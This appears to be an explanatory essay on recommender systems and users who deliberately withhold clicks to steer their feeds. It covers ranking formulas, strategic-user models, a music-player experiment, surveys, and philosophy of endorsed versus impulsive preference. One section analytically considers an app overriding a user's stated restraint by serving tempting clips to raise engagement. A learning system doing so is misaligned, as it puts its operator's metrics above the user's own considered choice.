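# Users who steer a learning system: endorsed preference or manipulation to correct

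## What a learning system sees when a user holds back a click

Recommender systems choose the few items a particular person will see from a stock far too large for anyone to look through. They order the feeds on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, and they pick songs on Spotify and films on Netflix. They mostly infer what people want from engagement instead of asking them. Engagement is measured behavior, such as which clips someone opens, how long she watches and whether she taps the like button. A "learner" here is any system that infers preferences from behavior and then acts on them, which includes AI assistants as well as feeds.

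Many users know that the system learns from their behavior, and some behave differently because of it. For example, a user may enjoy celebrity gossip clips but prefer to have a feed of science documentaries. When a gossip clip comes up, she scrolls past it, although she would like to watch it, because she hopes the app will stop offering them. Steering is changing one's behavior toward a learning system in order to change what it does later. Restraint is the form of steering she uses, in which a user skips a tempting item so that fewer like it appear.

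People disagree about whether an app should go along with a user who holds back a click to shape her feed. Some think she is choosing the feed she wants by the only means the app offers. Others think she is leaving a misleading record of her tastes, which a well-built system would correct for.

### From behavior to a ranking

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes how a social media feed comes about. The platform removes items that break its rules, narrows the remaining stock (potentially millions of items) to about 500 that might interest the user, gives each of these a score, and finally adjusts the order so that, for example, one creator does not fill the whole screen. A simplified version of the score, which Brown takes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, looks like this:

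Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − penalties

Pr is a predicted probability, and the penalties apply to likely fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. The predictions are based on how people similar to this user responded to items similar to this one. The user's own past behavior matters most in deciding who counts as similar.

Some invented numbers illustrate how restraint changes such a score. Suppose the app predicts that our user will like a gossip clip with probability 0.2, comment with probability 0.05 and share with probability 0.02, and that her expected viewing time is 0.5 on the platform's scale. The clip scores 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.55. A documentary with predictions of 0.1, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.3 scores 1.66, so the gossip clip ranks higher. If she stops tapping "like" but keeps watching, the gossip clip still scores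 about 2.35. If she scrolls past such clips for some weeks and the predictions fall to 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.1, the score drops to 0.58 and the documentaries move up. With these weights, most of the drop comes from viewing time, which is also the part of her behavior she can't change without giving up some enjoyment.

### What the ranking takes for granted

Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that people's choices show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) find this assumption throughout platforms' models of their users, and they give an everyday example of how it can fail. A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, and may be right. But the guest may also be hoping, while still eating, that someone will move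 the bowl away.

Designers also usually assume that a response depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call such behavior exogenous, meaning that a user would "like" a given video with the same probability whichever algorithm served it. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, describe the same premise as a static view of preferences, in which people simply consume the content they like. If this premise holds, every skipped gossip clip is evidence of a stable taste, and the platform can keep using that evidence after it changes its algorithm.

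The two assumptions can fail separately. The guest at the party violates revealed preference but not exogeneity, since he would eat the chips regardless of who the host was or what the host concluded. Our user violates exogeneity, because she would watch the clip if she believed that the app learned nothing from her.

Researchers disagree about how accurate the exogeneity assumption is. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects users mostly to pick whatever they like best at the moment, but allows that some will act on a "mental model" of the recommender. One TikTok user, for example, told Haupt and colleagues of taking care to skip videos from the "wrong" categories. *PILOT* (2025), a paper on tools for shaping one's own feed, notes that some people avoid posts they would otherwise engage with because they fear what the algorithm will send next. That fear has some basis. A participant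 in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had once liked a conspiracy theory post and got a flood of similar ones. Cen and colleagues tested the assumption in an experiment and found that music listeners changed their behavior depending on what they believed about the algorithm.

Even when a user isn't trying to steer the system, a single act can reflect several states of mind. Brown imagines a person who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds, and gives six possible explanations. The person may want more videos like the second; may have stopped only because it was eye-catching, without preferring either kind; may think the second a waste of time and want more like the first; may think both a waste of time and want something else; may have looked up because a spouse was talking; or may have watched out of hatred. The system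 receives the same twelve seconds of viewing in every case. Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that people's preferences cannot be inferred from their observed choices alone.

Restraint makes skips ambiguous too. A user may scroll past a clip because it bores her, because she has already seen it, or because she very much wants to watch it but decides not to. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that clicks and viewing time mostly capture fast, emotional reactions, because these are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments. If that is right, restraint is unusual because it comes from a considered judgment but appears in the log as a swipe after half a second, just like a very fast reaction.

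### The naive user and the strategic user

Cen and colleagues put the difference between the two kinds of behavior into a small model. Let Z be an item and B a behavior, such as watching for fifty seconds and tapping "like". At each step t, from 1 to T, the platform offers an item Zₜ, the user responds with Bₜ, and she receives a payoff U(Zₜ, Bₜ), which measures what that response to that item is worth to her. A naive user looks no further than this payoff. At each step she picks

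the Bₜ that maximizes U(Zₜ, Bₜ).

Nothing about the algorithm appears in that rule. A strategic user has a belief about the algorithm, written A: a rule that takes the whole history of items and responses so far and produces the next item. She chooses a policy π, a plan for how to respond to whatever comes up, and she picks

the π that maximizes E[ Σ U(Zₜ, Bₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

E is the average she expects given her belief A, which need not be correct. She adds up the payoffs of the whole series, taking into account that her response to this item will affect which items come later. When T is 1, no items come later, so the rule reduces to the naive one. "Strategic" here means only that the user looks ahead, not that she is dishonest.

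Their example is a cat video on Instagram. A user would enjoy it, but she prefers many other things to cats and believes that if she shows any interest, she will see only cat videos from then on. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a cat video is worth 1 to her, other videos are worth 2, and there are ten steps. If she watches, she gets 1 now and 1 at each of the nine later steps, for a total of 10. If she passes, she gets 0 now and 2 at each later step, for a total of 18. The naive user watches and the strategic user passes. Even with only three steps, passing gives her 4 and watching gives her 3, provided that her belief about the algorithm is right. If watching one cat video changed nothing, she would give up 1 by passing and gain nothing later.

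Users with exactly the same tastes can also leave different data because they hold different beliefs about what the system tracks. A user who thinks Instagram tracks viewing time stops a video early, while one who thinks it counts only likes and comments can watch to the end without liking or commenting, and so gives up little or nothing.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), the paper from which this model derives, shows why a crude learner might lead someone to hold back clicks. (Its definitions differ a little, since its user cares about where the platform's beliefs settle in the long run.) Its imaginary platform recognizes only three types of user: those who click on horror films, those who click on comedies and those who click on anything. Suppose a horror fan enjoys 80 percent of the horror films and 10 percent of the comedies. If she clicks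 on everything she enjoys, the platform classifies her as someone who clicks on anything and serves half comedy, half horror, so she enjoys 45 percent of her feed. If she doesn't click on the comedies, it classifies her as a horror viewer and serves almost nothing else, so she enjoys nearly 80 percent. The platform also gains, since its only goal in this example is clicks.

The platform has learned nothing about which comedies she likes, because she never clicked on one. When it considers a new algorithm, say one that demotes toxic posts and with them some of her favorite horror films, it may predict that she will click less, when she would actually turn to the comedies and click more. Cen and colleagues prove that such errors can be large even when the new algorithm is very close to the old one. The platform therefore has a practical reason to account for steering, even if it has no doubt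 about the user's sincerity or good sense.

### Planning ahead and being of two minds

The horror fan likes her few comedies without regret and would gladly watch them if the platform did not draw the wrong conclusion. The gossip viewer plans in the same way, but she also feels an impulse to watch the clip that conflicts with her endorsed preference, the one she stands behind on reflection, for a feed without it. (Philosophers differ on what makes a preference endorsed.) Cen and colleagues distinguish steering from this kind of conflict in a footnote. They write that steering concerns how a user understands the algorithm and communicates with it, and that the conflict between "junk" and "healthy" preferences is a distinct phenomenon, which they leave to Kleinberg and colleagues.

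Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay or leave. The reflective self tries to foresee the person's own weakness during the session, but not what the platform will learn from a click. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. They assume this at the outset rather than infer it from data, and anyone who thinks enjoying gossip matters in its own right will want to dispute it.

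The distinction matters for the running example because a single payoff U can represent the user only after we choose what it measures. Let U measure enjoyment in the moment, and suppose that gossip gives her 2 and a documentary 1. Over ten steps, watching gossip yields 20 and restraint yields 9, so a strategic user with that U would never hold back. Now let U measure what she endorses, with −1 for gossip and 1 for a documentary. Passing on gossip gives her 0 instead of −1, so it is the better response even if the app learns nothing from it, and the change in her feed is a further benefit. The equations do not determine which measure a learner ought to serve.

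The two phenomena can also occur together in one person, as they do in her. She may hold back from clicking on gossip now because she doubts that she will resist it tonight, when she is tired, and a feed without gossip would spare her the effort. Cen and colleagues allow for such mixtures. Some of their participants kept separate accounts for different kinds of content, and the paper suggests inconsistent preferences as a possible reason.

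### Two meanings of "correct for it"

Suppose the app detects that she is steering it. Perhaps she lingers slightly longer on gossip than on other things she skips, or people with her history usually watch gossip clips. The app correctly estimates that gossip attracts her more than her skips suggest, but that doesn't settle what it should do with the estimate.

The app can use the estimate to correct its reading of what she is trying to tell it. It infers that she is drawn to gossip but does not want it in her feed, and that her skips were a request, so it stops filling the feed with gossip. Or it can override her choice by treating the suppressed impulse as her true preference and the skips as noise, and serve her the clips anyway. An app may be built to do this to raise its click rate, or because its designers sincerely believe that people want what they enjoy.

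The literature on steering mostly deals with the milder sense. Haupt and colleagues compare a platform that assumes its users act naively with one that expects them to steer and designs its policy accordingly. They assume that both platforms want exactly what the user wants, so a platform that allows for steering can only be trying to serve her better, and the question of overriding her does not come up. Nothing guarantees that this assumption holds on real platforms. Cen and colleagues describe how a company that notices people being selective with the "like" button might start to track how fast they scroll, hoping that they control this less, and how users might then learn to control their scrolling too. They expect such a contest to reduce trust. They also regard correction as very hard in practice, even for a platform with good intentions, because people steer for many reasons and in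 many ways.

An observer also can't always tell which of the two is going on. After weeks of skips, the app might put one comedy in the horror fan's feed and one gossip clip in the other woman's. The horror fan would be pleased, since she never objected to the occasional comedy, only to a feed that was half comedy. The app would have inferred her preference correctly. But it would have overridden the other woman, who wanted the clips gone, even though it did the same thing to both women and had the same kind of evidence.

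The dispute therefore depends on what "correct for it" means. If it means correcting the reading, both sides want the learner to find out what the user is asking for, but they disagree about whether inference is more reliable than taking her behavior at face value. If it means overriding her choice, better inference will not end the disagreement, because the two sides may agree on every fact about her, including how much she would enjoy the clip, and still disagree about whose judgment should decide what she sees. When a user resists something tempting in order to change what a system will show her, should the system treat her restraint as the preference to act on, and what, if anything, would entitle it to act on the impulse instead?

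## How often people steer their feeds, and for what reasons

The gossip viewer and the horror fan are imaginary. If few real people behave as they do, a platform loses little by taking every skip literally. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* predicts that strategic behavior by users, "if existent at all", will be limited and that much of it will consist of promoting favorite creators, but the paper does not measure either.

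It is hard to tell from ordinary platform logs whether users are steering their feeds. When a user taps "like" more often than she did last month, she may be enjoying the songs more, or she may be trying to influence what comes next. Her taps also change which songs she gets, so her behavior and her feed change together. Cen and colleagues therefore built their own music player, so they could change what people believed about the algorithm without changing the music.

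### The music player experiment

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people from an online panel. They excluded 28 who had technical trouble, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behavior was extreme, leaving 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions, using a player with like, dislike, skip and restart buttons. The player chose songs at random from a bank of 196 popular tracks in 16 genres, and participants' actions did not affect which song came next. Any systematic difference between groups therefore had to come from what the researchers told them.

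At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would analyze their behavior and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half only that the study was about what music people in general like. In the model of strategic users, the stated purpose changes how far ahead the listener has to plan. Everyone then did a warm-up session, behaving as they would on Spotify. Before the next session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about how it worked. Crossing the two purposes with the three descriptions gives six groups (a "3-by-2" design), and naive users would behave alike in all of them.

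Participants told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, counting both likes and dislikes, while those told that listening time mattered rated 6.4. The uninformed group fell roughly in the middle. People promised recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than people who were not, skipped about three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song.

Most of this steering requires no restraint. A like takes one tap and doesn't interrupt the music, so people can give more of them without giving anything up. Fast skips come closer to restraint. Cen and colleagues suggest that people who expected recommendations sifted through songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback, rather than staying with the ones they enjoyed. If so, some of them gave up pleasure now for better songs later. But skipping a dull song is no sacrifice, and the experiment can't show which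 of the skipped songs they would have liked.

Some results are also weaker than the headline figures. People who believe that listening time matters should stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the others early, so their listening times should vary more from song to song. Participants showed this pattern, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06, short of the usual standard of significance). Participants with recommendations at stake also did not respond more strongly than other participants to information about what the algorithm tracks, which Cen and colleagues call surprising. They suggest that listeners arrive believing that likes count for more than listening time, and fall back on that belief when they have something to gain.

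### Were the participants just being obliging?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call experimenter demand. A participant who hears that likes matter might press "like" more often just to cooperate. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that experimenter demand explains their results.

Their best evidence comes from promising half the participants recommendations. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose and had little way to guess what the other half had read. The description didn't say which behavior the algorithm would track, yet the promise changed behavior on every measure, including clicks on controls that no instruction mentioned. However, people who expected something for themselves may just have paid closer attention.

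Cen and colleagues also point to changes in behavior that participants' instructions didn't mention. Those who were told about listening time gave about three fewer likes and dislikes than the uninformed group. It makes sense for a strategic user to stop tapping a button that she thinks no longer counts. Cen and colleagues cite the change in listening times among those told about likes as a second example and call it significant, but their own results give p = 0.06, so this argument rests mainly on the difference in likes and dislikes.

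The last argument is that younger and older participants responded differently. When they expected recommendations, participants under 35 made 5.6 more fast skips and older ones made 1.3 more, while the older participants added more likes and dislikes. A general wish to please the researcher should not produce this difference. However, only the difference in skipping is statistically significant, and younger and older people might have different ideas about what would please a researcher.

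A comparison of heavy and light users of music services also supports the strategic explanation. When they expected recommendations, people who used such services more than once a week rated 4.7 more songs, while less frequent users rated 1.5 more. People who care more about future songs should put more effort into influencing them, but there is no obvious reason they would be more obedient.

We can therefore fairly conclude that people adapt their behavior to what they believe about an algorithm. The average increase of 3.6 ratings doesn't show how many people do so, since it could come from everyone giving slightly more ratings or from a minority giving many more. Participants were also told what the algorithm tracked, which real platforms seldom tell their users.

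### What people say they do

Researchers have mostly studied how common steering is in daily life by asking users about it. After their experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants an open-ended question about the platforms they use. Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) ran a survey on a similar site, Prolific, for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, a paper mainly about steering meant to change other people's feeds. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed users of Chinese apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

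| Study | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Participants in the music experiment | Whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it | About 47% described steering, 28% did not, 25% were unclear |
| Haupt and colleagues | 100 US TikTok users, winter 2022–23 | Which actions they take to curate their feed | Nearly 60% described some action |
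| Fedorova and colleagues | 100 US users of various platforms, May 2025 | Whether they had ever interacted with an item to get more like it, or avoided one to get less | 68 had interacted, 62 had avoided |
| Li and colleagues | 34 interviewees, winter 2022 to spring 2023 | How they respond to recommendation algorithms | 20 ignored or swiped past posts on purpose |

The 47 percent figure is imprecise. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the free-text answers in ten separate sessions and averaged the results. They told it to count an answer as steering only if the person clearly anticipated an effect on future recommendations and changed their behavior because of it. The results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the "yes" category, so the range within one standard deviation of the average runs from 28 to 66 percent. The question also gave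 examples of steering, which may have helped people remember doing it or suggested answers to them.

The wording of the other surveys matters too, because asking which actions people take to curate a feed assumes that they take some. Haupt and colleagues also counted explicit feedback, such as following a creator or pressing a "not interested" button, and 17 percent of their respondents mentioned it. These are ordinary uses of the controls, and a platform can treat them as showing what the user wants.

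Fedorova and colleagues came closer to measuring restraint, because they asked separately about avoiding an item so that the platform would recommend it less. But they didn't ask whether the person had wanted to watch it. The gossip viewer would truthfully answer yes to the question about avoidance, and so would someone who scrolls quickly past detergent advertisements to see fewer of them.

Li and colleagues use the term "intentional implicit feedback" for actions such as swiping, searching or lingering when a user does them on purpose to shape the feed, although the system records them as ordinary behavior. In their interviews, deliberate swiping was the most common kind, but the 20 people who did it mostly described swiping past posts that didn't interest them. A system that takes such a swipe to mean "not interested" is correct, even though the swipe is deliberate.

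None of these samples represents users in general. With 100 respondents, chance alone can move a figure near 60 percent by about ten points in either direction. People who do paid tasks online may also know more than most about how platforms track behavior. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 92 of 100 believed that their interactions affected their own recommendations, whereas *PILOT* cites earlier research in which some users did not know that an algorithm arranged their feeds. Still, four studies with different questions, on different platforms and in two countries, all found deliberate steering among a large share of participants, so the expectation that it hardly exists is probably wrong. Field experiments on real platforms would be better evidence, and Cen and colleagues call them the natural next step.

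### Why they do it

A user's reason for steering determines what she would want the learner to conclude from it. The reasons users gave in these studies fall into roughly five groups, though one person can have several at once.

**Helping the system learn.** One participant in the music experiment loved Blink-182 and punk in general but hated one of the band's songs. She gave it a thumbs-up anyway, in the hope of hearing similar bands. A man whom Li and colleagues interviewed gave more time to snowboarding videos, a new interest, than to badminton, which the app had already learned he liked. Such users exaggerate to teach the system about an interest. The music listener wanted it to infer that she liked punk and to disregard the song itself. The snowboarder wanted it to explore a new subject, and would presumably have been annoyed if it had inferred that he was tired of badminton.

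**Avoiding too much of a liked thing.** Another music listener sometimes likes a song but withholds the thumbs-up, so as not to fill the feed with similar artists. In interviews by Li and colleagues, 18 of the 34 participants mentioned wanting more variety as a purpose. One of them watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, then got so much material on AI that they stopped opening the app until it subsided. These users want the learner to pick up that they like the thing in small amounts, but a missing like doesn't show this. If the learner treats it as a lack of interest and removes the artist altogether, the user loses something she enjoyed.

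**Self-control.** The gossip viewer is one example. She wants the learner to leave the clips out, however much they attract her. Real examples are harder to find. One TikTok user in the survey by Haupt and colleagues deliberately likes animal and comedy videos to get a break when the feed gets too dark. This may be self-control, but the user doesn't say whether the dark videos were tempting or merely unpleasant, and steers by adding likes rather than withholding them.

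Some people steer to keep the system from drawing any conclusion about them. One TikTok user was keenly interested in religion but preferred to pursue it somewhere less frivolous. A shop worker avoided videos about retail so as not to see work in their free time. Participants in the music experiment used private browsing to look up embarrassing things, partly because they feared the advertisements that would follow. One of them went much further on YouTube, liking videos they disliked, disliking videos they liked and leaving some to play in an empty room, to keep the algorithm from working out their tastes. This person used their subscriptions to find what they wanted to see. A correct guess by the app would not help most of these people. If TikTok inferred the first user's interest in religion from other evidence and showed them sermons, it would be acting against their wishes even though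 the inference was correct.

**Protecting a profile from stray clicks.** A person may worry that letting a friend look up music on her phone will change her own recommendations. One participant in the music experiment kept many YouTube accounts so that a link from a friend would not affect the main one. A search for a practical purpose can cause the same problem. A woman interviewed by Li and colleagues looked up exam centers and then got posts about good-luck rituals, which she did not believe in and which made her anxious. These users want the learner to disregard such activity because it reflects someone else's taste or a need that has passed.

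Some steering fits none of these groups, such as liking a video to help its creator reach other people.

The reasons matter most when the behavior is identical. Suppose three people each skip a gossip clip they would have enjoyed. The first worries that watching it will bring too much gossip, but would welcome a clip now and then. The second is exercising self-control and would prefer none. The third is embarrassed by the interest and may not mind gossip as long as it doesn't appear when a colleague is looking at the screen. A system that treats all three skips as requests for no gossip gives the second person what she wants and deprives the first of clips he would welcome. It may do either to the third.

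### How much of it is resisting temptation

Neither the experiment nor the surveys show how many people steer their feeds to resist temptation. Cen and colleagues write that evidence on the relative importance of people's reasons is lacking. Their list of themes from the free-text answers has no separate heading for self-control.

*Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* (2024) offers indirect evidence about motive. One Instagram user sometimes enjoyed the suggested posts but would still rank them last because they hadn't chosen to see them. This is close to an endorsed preference that conflicts with enjoyment, though the user objected to the lack of choice, regardless of what the posts were about. The user was also describing an ideal feed, not reporting that they had held back a click to influence a real one.

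*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) examines self-control in people who struggled with their use of Facebook. One participant wanted to see only posts from things they had chosen to follow, "whether that's petitions or science papers". The study tested changes to the site's design, such as removing the newsfeed. It shows that people want help against distraction, which makes the gossip viewer plausible, but it does not show that they seek that help by training the algorithm.

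Three of the people Li and colleagues interviewed went further than skipping and switched off personalization on Xiaohongshu, either for privacy or to avoid addiction. Two of them cited privacy, so as few as one may have done it to avoid addiction. All three later switched personalization back on because the feed had become much less relevant and engaging. Someone afraid of addiction presumably wanted a less engaging feed. Switching back might mean that they gave in to impulse or that they had learned how much they valued the feed, and the interviews don't establish which.

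Haupt and colleagues asked their 100 TikTok users to imagine a private mode in which the app kept no record of what they watched. If someone would watch a clip in that mode but skips it now, concern about the record must be holding her back. Most respondents would change nothing, 45 without giving a particular reason and 14 because they expected the app to personalize their feeds less well. Ten would watch things they avoided being associated with, such as embarrassing or risky material. Nine would explore new kinds of content, and another nine would watch things they currently avoided to keep them from clogging their feeds.

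Those last nine are the closest these surveys come to counting people who practice restraint. But the number combines two of the reasons above, because a feed can clog with things people like in moderation as well as things they would rather not want. It also leaves out anyone who would resist the clip even in private, because they would have told the researchers that a private mode would change nothing.

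A platform could get a better answer by giving a random sample of users a private mode and comparing what they watch there with what they watch when their viewing affects their feeds. The difference would show how much people avoid watching for the sake of their feeds. To separate the two reasons, the platform would also have to ask these users whether they would like an occasional clip of the kind they skip, if they could trust the app not to follow it with more. Someone who fears getting too many such clips would probably say yes. Someone resisting temptation might refuse or ask for them only on weekends.

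## Why restraint might show what a person endorses, and why it might not

When the gossip viewer scrolls past a clip she would enjoy, she seems to side with one of her desires against another. If so, a learner has some reason to give her skip more weight than an ordinary skip. The best-known account of what taking sides involves is in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), and much of the case for trusting restraint depends on it.

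### The unwilling addict

Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Pomona College course notes on his paper set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch a clip. The first-order desire that moves a person to act is her will. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. It is a second-order volition if she also wants that first-order desire to be her will. Suppose a doctor wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but has no wish to take the drug. He has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

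Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Another addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt thinks caring about this is what makes someone a person, so he calls the second addict a wanton, as he does animals and small children.

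The simplified ranking formula in Brown's paper treats every user as a wanton, since it has no term for which attractions the user wants to act on. But the gossip viewer doesn't want her taste for gossip to determine how she spends her evenings, though she may have nothing against the taste itself and may even find it endearing.

Frankfurt was not writing about feeds, but his account supports the following argument for trusting her restraint:

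1. She wants to watch the clip, and nothing stops her.
2. She skips it and so gives up some enjoyment.
3. People don't usually give something up for nothing, so she must want something else more, namely a feed without gossip.
4. She therefore doesn't want her desire for gossip to be the one that moves her.
5. When a person's desires conflict, the one she wants to be moved by is more truly her own.
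6. So the skip speaks for her, and the clicks she makes when she gives in do not.

The horror fan shows that the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. She likes comedies and doesn't object to acting on that liking, but she still skips them. When someone skips something she would enjoy, that is evidence she cares about her future feed. A learner needs to know more about her to conclude that she disowns the impulse to watch it.

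The last step also dismisses the clicks too quickly. Frankfurt describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction but would take the drug whatever he thought of it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do, but differ in whether it expresses who they are. Someone who watches forty gossip clips in a row at one in the morning may be like either addict, so the app can't conclude from the clips alone that she wishes she had stopped.

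### A desire about a desire

Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, attacks the fifth step. He asks why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. Second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires", he writes, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. The gossip viewer may want her liking for documentaries to win and also wish she were less strict with herself. Counting levels doesn't tell us which of these wishes is her own view.

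Frankfurt foresaw the problem and answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one desire, after which no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary because Frankfurt asserts that the series stops without explaining why it should stop there. According to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt asked in his later articles which of these higher-order elements a person identifies with wholeheartedly.

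Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any value in doing so. Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. So "what she most wants" can mean either what she desires most strongly or what she values most. The third step of the argument treats these as the same. What she gives up shows that some motive was stronger than her wish to watch the clip, but that motive need not be one of her values.

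For example, suppose the gossip viewer's mother always called gossip vulgar. Whenever a clip comes up, the viewer feels guilty, wants to act on the guilt, and skips. On Frankfurt's original account this seems to be enough, since she is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by. On Watson's account we also have to ask whether she would defend the skip when calm. He discusses people who remain averse to divorce although they see no reason to stay married. He attributes this aversion to upbringing and says it can be as foreign to a person's judgment as any appetite. If her guilt is like that, her skips don't show what she endorses.

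In other respects, Watson's account fits restraint better than Frankfurt's does. He thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, and their views about their own desires follow from the answer. Someone curating a feed is probably thinking about documentaries, and may never have asked which of her desires she wants to be moved by.

Watson also accepts that people can value what they have an impulse to do. People value eating partly because they get hungry, and they would lose something if a capsule replaced dinner. He contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One sees some good in sex but more in celibacy, so he gives up something he values. The other thinks his inclinations are the work of the devil, so from his own point of view he loses nothing. Two people who skip gossip could differ in the same way even if their logs were identical. One thinks gossip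 is fun but gives it up for something better, while the other sees no good in it. The first might be glad of a ten-minute digest on Saturdays, but the second would find it one more temptation.

The appeal to a cool moment has its own difficulties. Watson admits that it is something of a fiction that most people have a worked-out plan of life. He also notes that a desire can influence someone's judgment while it lasts, so at midnight the gossip viewer may sincerely think the clips are worth her time. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) argues that a person can hold two best judgments at once, one more comprehensive than the other, and act on the less comprehensive one. On this view, her midnight click may rest on a judgment that leaves out how she will feel about the feed tomorrow. That is a reason to prefer the skip, provided the skip reflects the more comprehensive judgment.

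### When the resolution is the mistake

Sometimes a person's resolution leaves out more of what she cares about than her impulse does. The Pomona notes include a prompt for students to think of someone who would be freer if she acted on the desires she wishes she didn't have. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that such people exist, and that acting against one's best judgment, which philosophers call akrasia, can be rational and even praiseworthy. She calls the praiseworthy kind "inverse akrasia".

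Arpaly gives the example of Emily, a chemistry student, in an earlier article that the blog post *acting rationally* (2019) summarizes. Emily believes that she should finish her PhD, but she grows more and more dissatisfied because her talents lie elsewhere and the program doesn't suit her research interests. She doesn't consider these facts when she deliberates. One day she quits on an impulse, and she may call this irrational. Years later she can explain why it was right. Arpaly thinks Emily was more rational in quitting than she would have been in staying.

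Arpaly argues that people often act for reasons without deliberating, in reply to the objection that Emily was merely lucky because nobody can act for reasons she is unaware of. A tennis player has no time to think about a fast return, yet we credit her with a brilliant shot. Arpaly also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping slavery, but finds that he can't. Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, agrees that Huck's case refutes the view that defying one's best judgment is always irrational, and thinks it also refutes the view that people are not responsible for what they do from motives they wish did not move them.

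Suppose the gossip viewer has moved to a new city, and her sister calls every Sunday. They talk about celebrities because that is the easiest subject for them. When the viewer thinks about her feed, she considers only what she learns from each clip and concludes that gossip is a waste of time. But she is drawn to the clips partly because they give her something to share with her sister. Her impulse to watch them reflects something she cares about that her resolution leaves out.

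Arpaly doesn't advise anyone to act against their own judgment. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post on her book, explains why by distinguishing an account of what it would be rational for someone to do from an instruction manual, which gives advice a person can follow. "Go against your best judgment" can't be followed, because anyone who accepted it would have changed their judgment. An app doesn't face this difficulty, because it could treat the viewer's resolution as mistaken and act on her impulse while she went on believing in the resolution. Arpaly's argument therefore gives some support to overriding the resolution, although she was not writing about software.

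The support is limited because an app can estimate how strongly gossip attracts someone, but Arpaly's argument depends on why it does. Emily was dissatisfied because the program suited her badly, and her dissatisfaction would presumably have faded in a better one, whereas a smoker's craving persists whether or not there is any reason to smoke the next cigarette. An app can't tell from a high predicted viewing time which of these the gossip viewer's impulse resembles. It would have to find out whether the impulse varies with her reason for watching, for instance whether it grows before the Sunday calls and weakens while her sister is traveling.

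A commenter on the blog post objects that doing what one thinks rational is surely rational, since it is one's best guess even if it turns out badly. The reply is that people in Arpaly's cases misjudge what their own beliefs and desires, taken together, support, rather than simply having bad luck. Defending an app with Arpaly's argument would require showing that the viewer had misjudged her own concerns in this way, not just that she would have enjoyed the clip, which is much easier to show.

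### Designers and the true self

*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) warns against using what a person approves of to decide which part of her is the real one, a judgment both sides of this dispute are tempted to make. An alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to drink did not move her, and the desire may still be central to who she is. The paper separates which desires are a person's own from which ones should be. A designer could therefore accept that gossip is a large part of someone's character and still leave it out of her feed.

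People's own values influence what they see as someone else's true self. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see a person's true self in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad, and that what they considered good depended on their own values.

A post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog tentatively suggests why reflection seems to matter so much in the philosophers' examples. When someone feels an urge that she completely rejects on reflection, the urge is usually toward something bad, such as a drug. We conclude that the urge isn't part of her true self. The post suggests that we conclude this because we think the behavior is bad, although we believe our reason is that she rejects the urge.

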